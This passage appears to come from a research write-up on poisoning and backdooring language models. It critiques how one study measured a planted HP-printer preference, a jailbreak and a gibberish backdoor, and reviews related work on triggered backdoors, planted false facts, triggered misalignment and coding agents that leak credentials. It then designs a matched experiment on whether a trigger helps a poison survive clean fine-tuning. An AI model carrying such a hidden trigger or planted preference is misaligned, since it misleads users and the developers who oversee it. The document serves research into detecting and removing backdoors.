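Suppose an unpoisoned model gives the sentence favoring HP log-odds of −0.2 against the one favoring Epson, and the poison raises this to 0.3. The test counts this as a success for the attacker. But if the model had to write one of the two sentences, its chance of choosing HP would have risen only from 45% to 57%. A real chatbot might write neither and answer that both brands make good printers. The test would also miss an increase in the log-odds from −3 to −2.5.

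A similar test of the jailbreak could have compared the probabilities of a harmful answer and a refusal. It might have found a slight effect that the safety classifier missed.

Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure how strong most of the attacks were before post-training. The attacks were designed for chat, which the pretrained models hadn't learned, so the researchers gave only a few sample outputs from that stage. Without a starting rate, we can't calculate how much of each effect survived. The gibberish backdoor could have weakened a lot and still worked almost every time, and the preferences might have started only slightly stronger than they ended.

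Short pretraining also makes the model sizes hard to compare. Models of all five sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues found that size had no clear effect except in prompt extraction, and suggest that incomplete training may be the reason.

### Later studies that keep the payload the same

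No published study seems to have planted the same payload with and without a trigger, at equal strength, and then compared later training on data that opposes the payload with later training on unrelated data. Several studies cover part of this comparison.

Hu and colleagues paired the same malicious command with two different triggers and put both versions through the same clean post-training, but they did not include a version without a trigger.

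Zhang and colleagues had suggested that developers deliberately plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs to learn which ones last. The language-switching backdoors in *Gaperon* (2025) are an example. They are useful for studying triggered backdoors at a more realistic scale, but on their own they can't show what difference the trigger makes.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) studies false facts planted during continual pretraining, in which a developer updates a model by pretraining it on new text. It reports that this poison can overwrite a model's internal representations of facts. This is evidence that false beliefs can take hold, but it doesn't show how well they survive clean training afterward.

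Clarke and colleagues come closer to varying only the trigger. A model they trained on risky financial advice became misaligned on every kind of prompt. When they added a trigger to those examples and mixed in general instructions, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger. However, they included the general instructions in the same training stage, so the experiment doesn't test whether the misalignment survives later training.

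Zhan and colleagues' coding agents provide the closest comparison that includes a later training stage. Clean SFT quickly removed the credential leak from a version that misfired on almost every input, while the original backdoor partly survived. This supports the argument, but the two versions differed in more than how often they misfired. Both also received the same later data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of opposition from that of the trigger.

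### A matched experiment

A preference for HP printers would be a good payload for the missing experiment. Small models can learn it, and a developer can easily include or leave out questions about printers. A behavior that appears in every answer wouldn't work as well, because almost any later training would either reinforce or oppose it.

Researchers could plant the preference in two models. The first would recommend HP whenever someone asks which printer to buy. The second would recommend HP only if the question contained a trigger phrase, and Epson otherwise.

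They would then make two copies of each model and give them clean SFT. One copy's data would contain nothing about printers. The other's would include printer questions without the trigger, paired with answers that recommend Epson. Both copies would get the same number of examples.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. The last column gives the chance that the model recommends HP in the two-parameter example, after the amount of training that reduces the untriggered preference to 0.67% when the data oppose it. For the triggered model, this is the chance when the trigger is present.

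| Poison | Later data on printers | If triggers decide | If opposition decides | Two-parameter example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trigger | None | Fades | Survives | 99.3% |
| No trigger | Recommend Epson | Fades | Fades | 0.67% |
| Trigger | None | Survives | Survives | 99.3% |
| Trigger | Recommend Epson | Survives | Fades | 98.6% |

The first and last rows matter most because the two simple rules give different answers there. In the two-parameter example, the trigger protects the behavior only when later data train the model against it. Real models would probably lose some of the preference even if the later data included no questions about printers, and that loss would measure spillover.

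A third copy of the triggered model should be trained on answers that recommend Epson when the trigger is present. If the backdoor survived this, the clean training was probably too weak to test anything. Unpoisoned models would also need each kind of later training, to show how often they recommend HP.

A fair comparison would require both poisons to be equally strong before clean training begins, and using the same amount of each wouldn't ensure this. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a topic-conditioned poison worked 64% to 72% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned, while a triggered jailbreak worked 56% to 96% of the time with 4.5% poisoned.

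Equal success rates wouldn't be enough either, because two backdoors that both work 100% of the time can differ in strength. Researchers could save each model at several points during the poisoned training and choose a pair with similar log-odds of recommending HP. If they poison pretraining data, they should measure the log-odds after the model has learned its chat format. They should also use the same tests for both models, including answers the models write themselves.

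An attacker might care more about a comparison with equal amounts of poison, since that shows which attack works better for the same effort. But the result would depend on both how easily a model learns the behavior and how long the behavior lasts.

The experiment would need many training runs because Hu and colleagues' results varied widely between runs of the same setting. If the standard deviation were 30 points, researchers would need about 16 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point difference. Copying each poisoned model before clean training would reduce the compute needed, because the copies start out identical and any difference between them must come from the later stage. Planting the preference during SFT and using DPO as the clean stage would take even less compute, but the results might not apply to poisons from pretraining.
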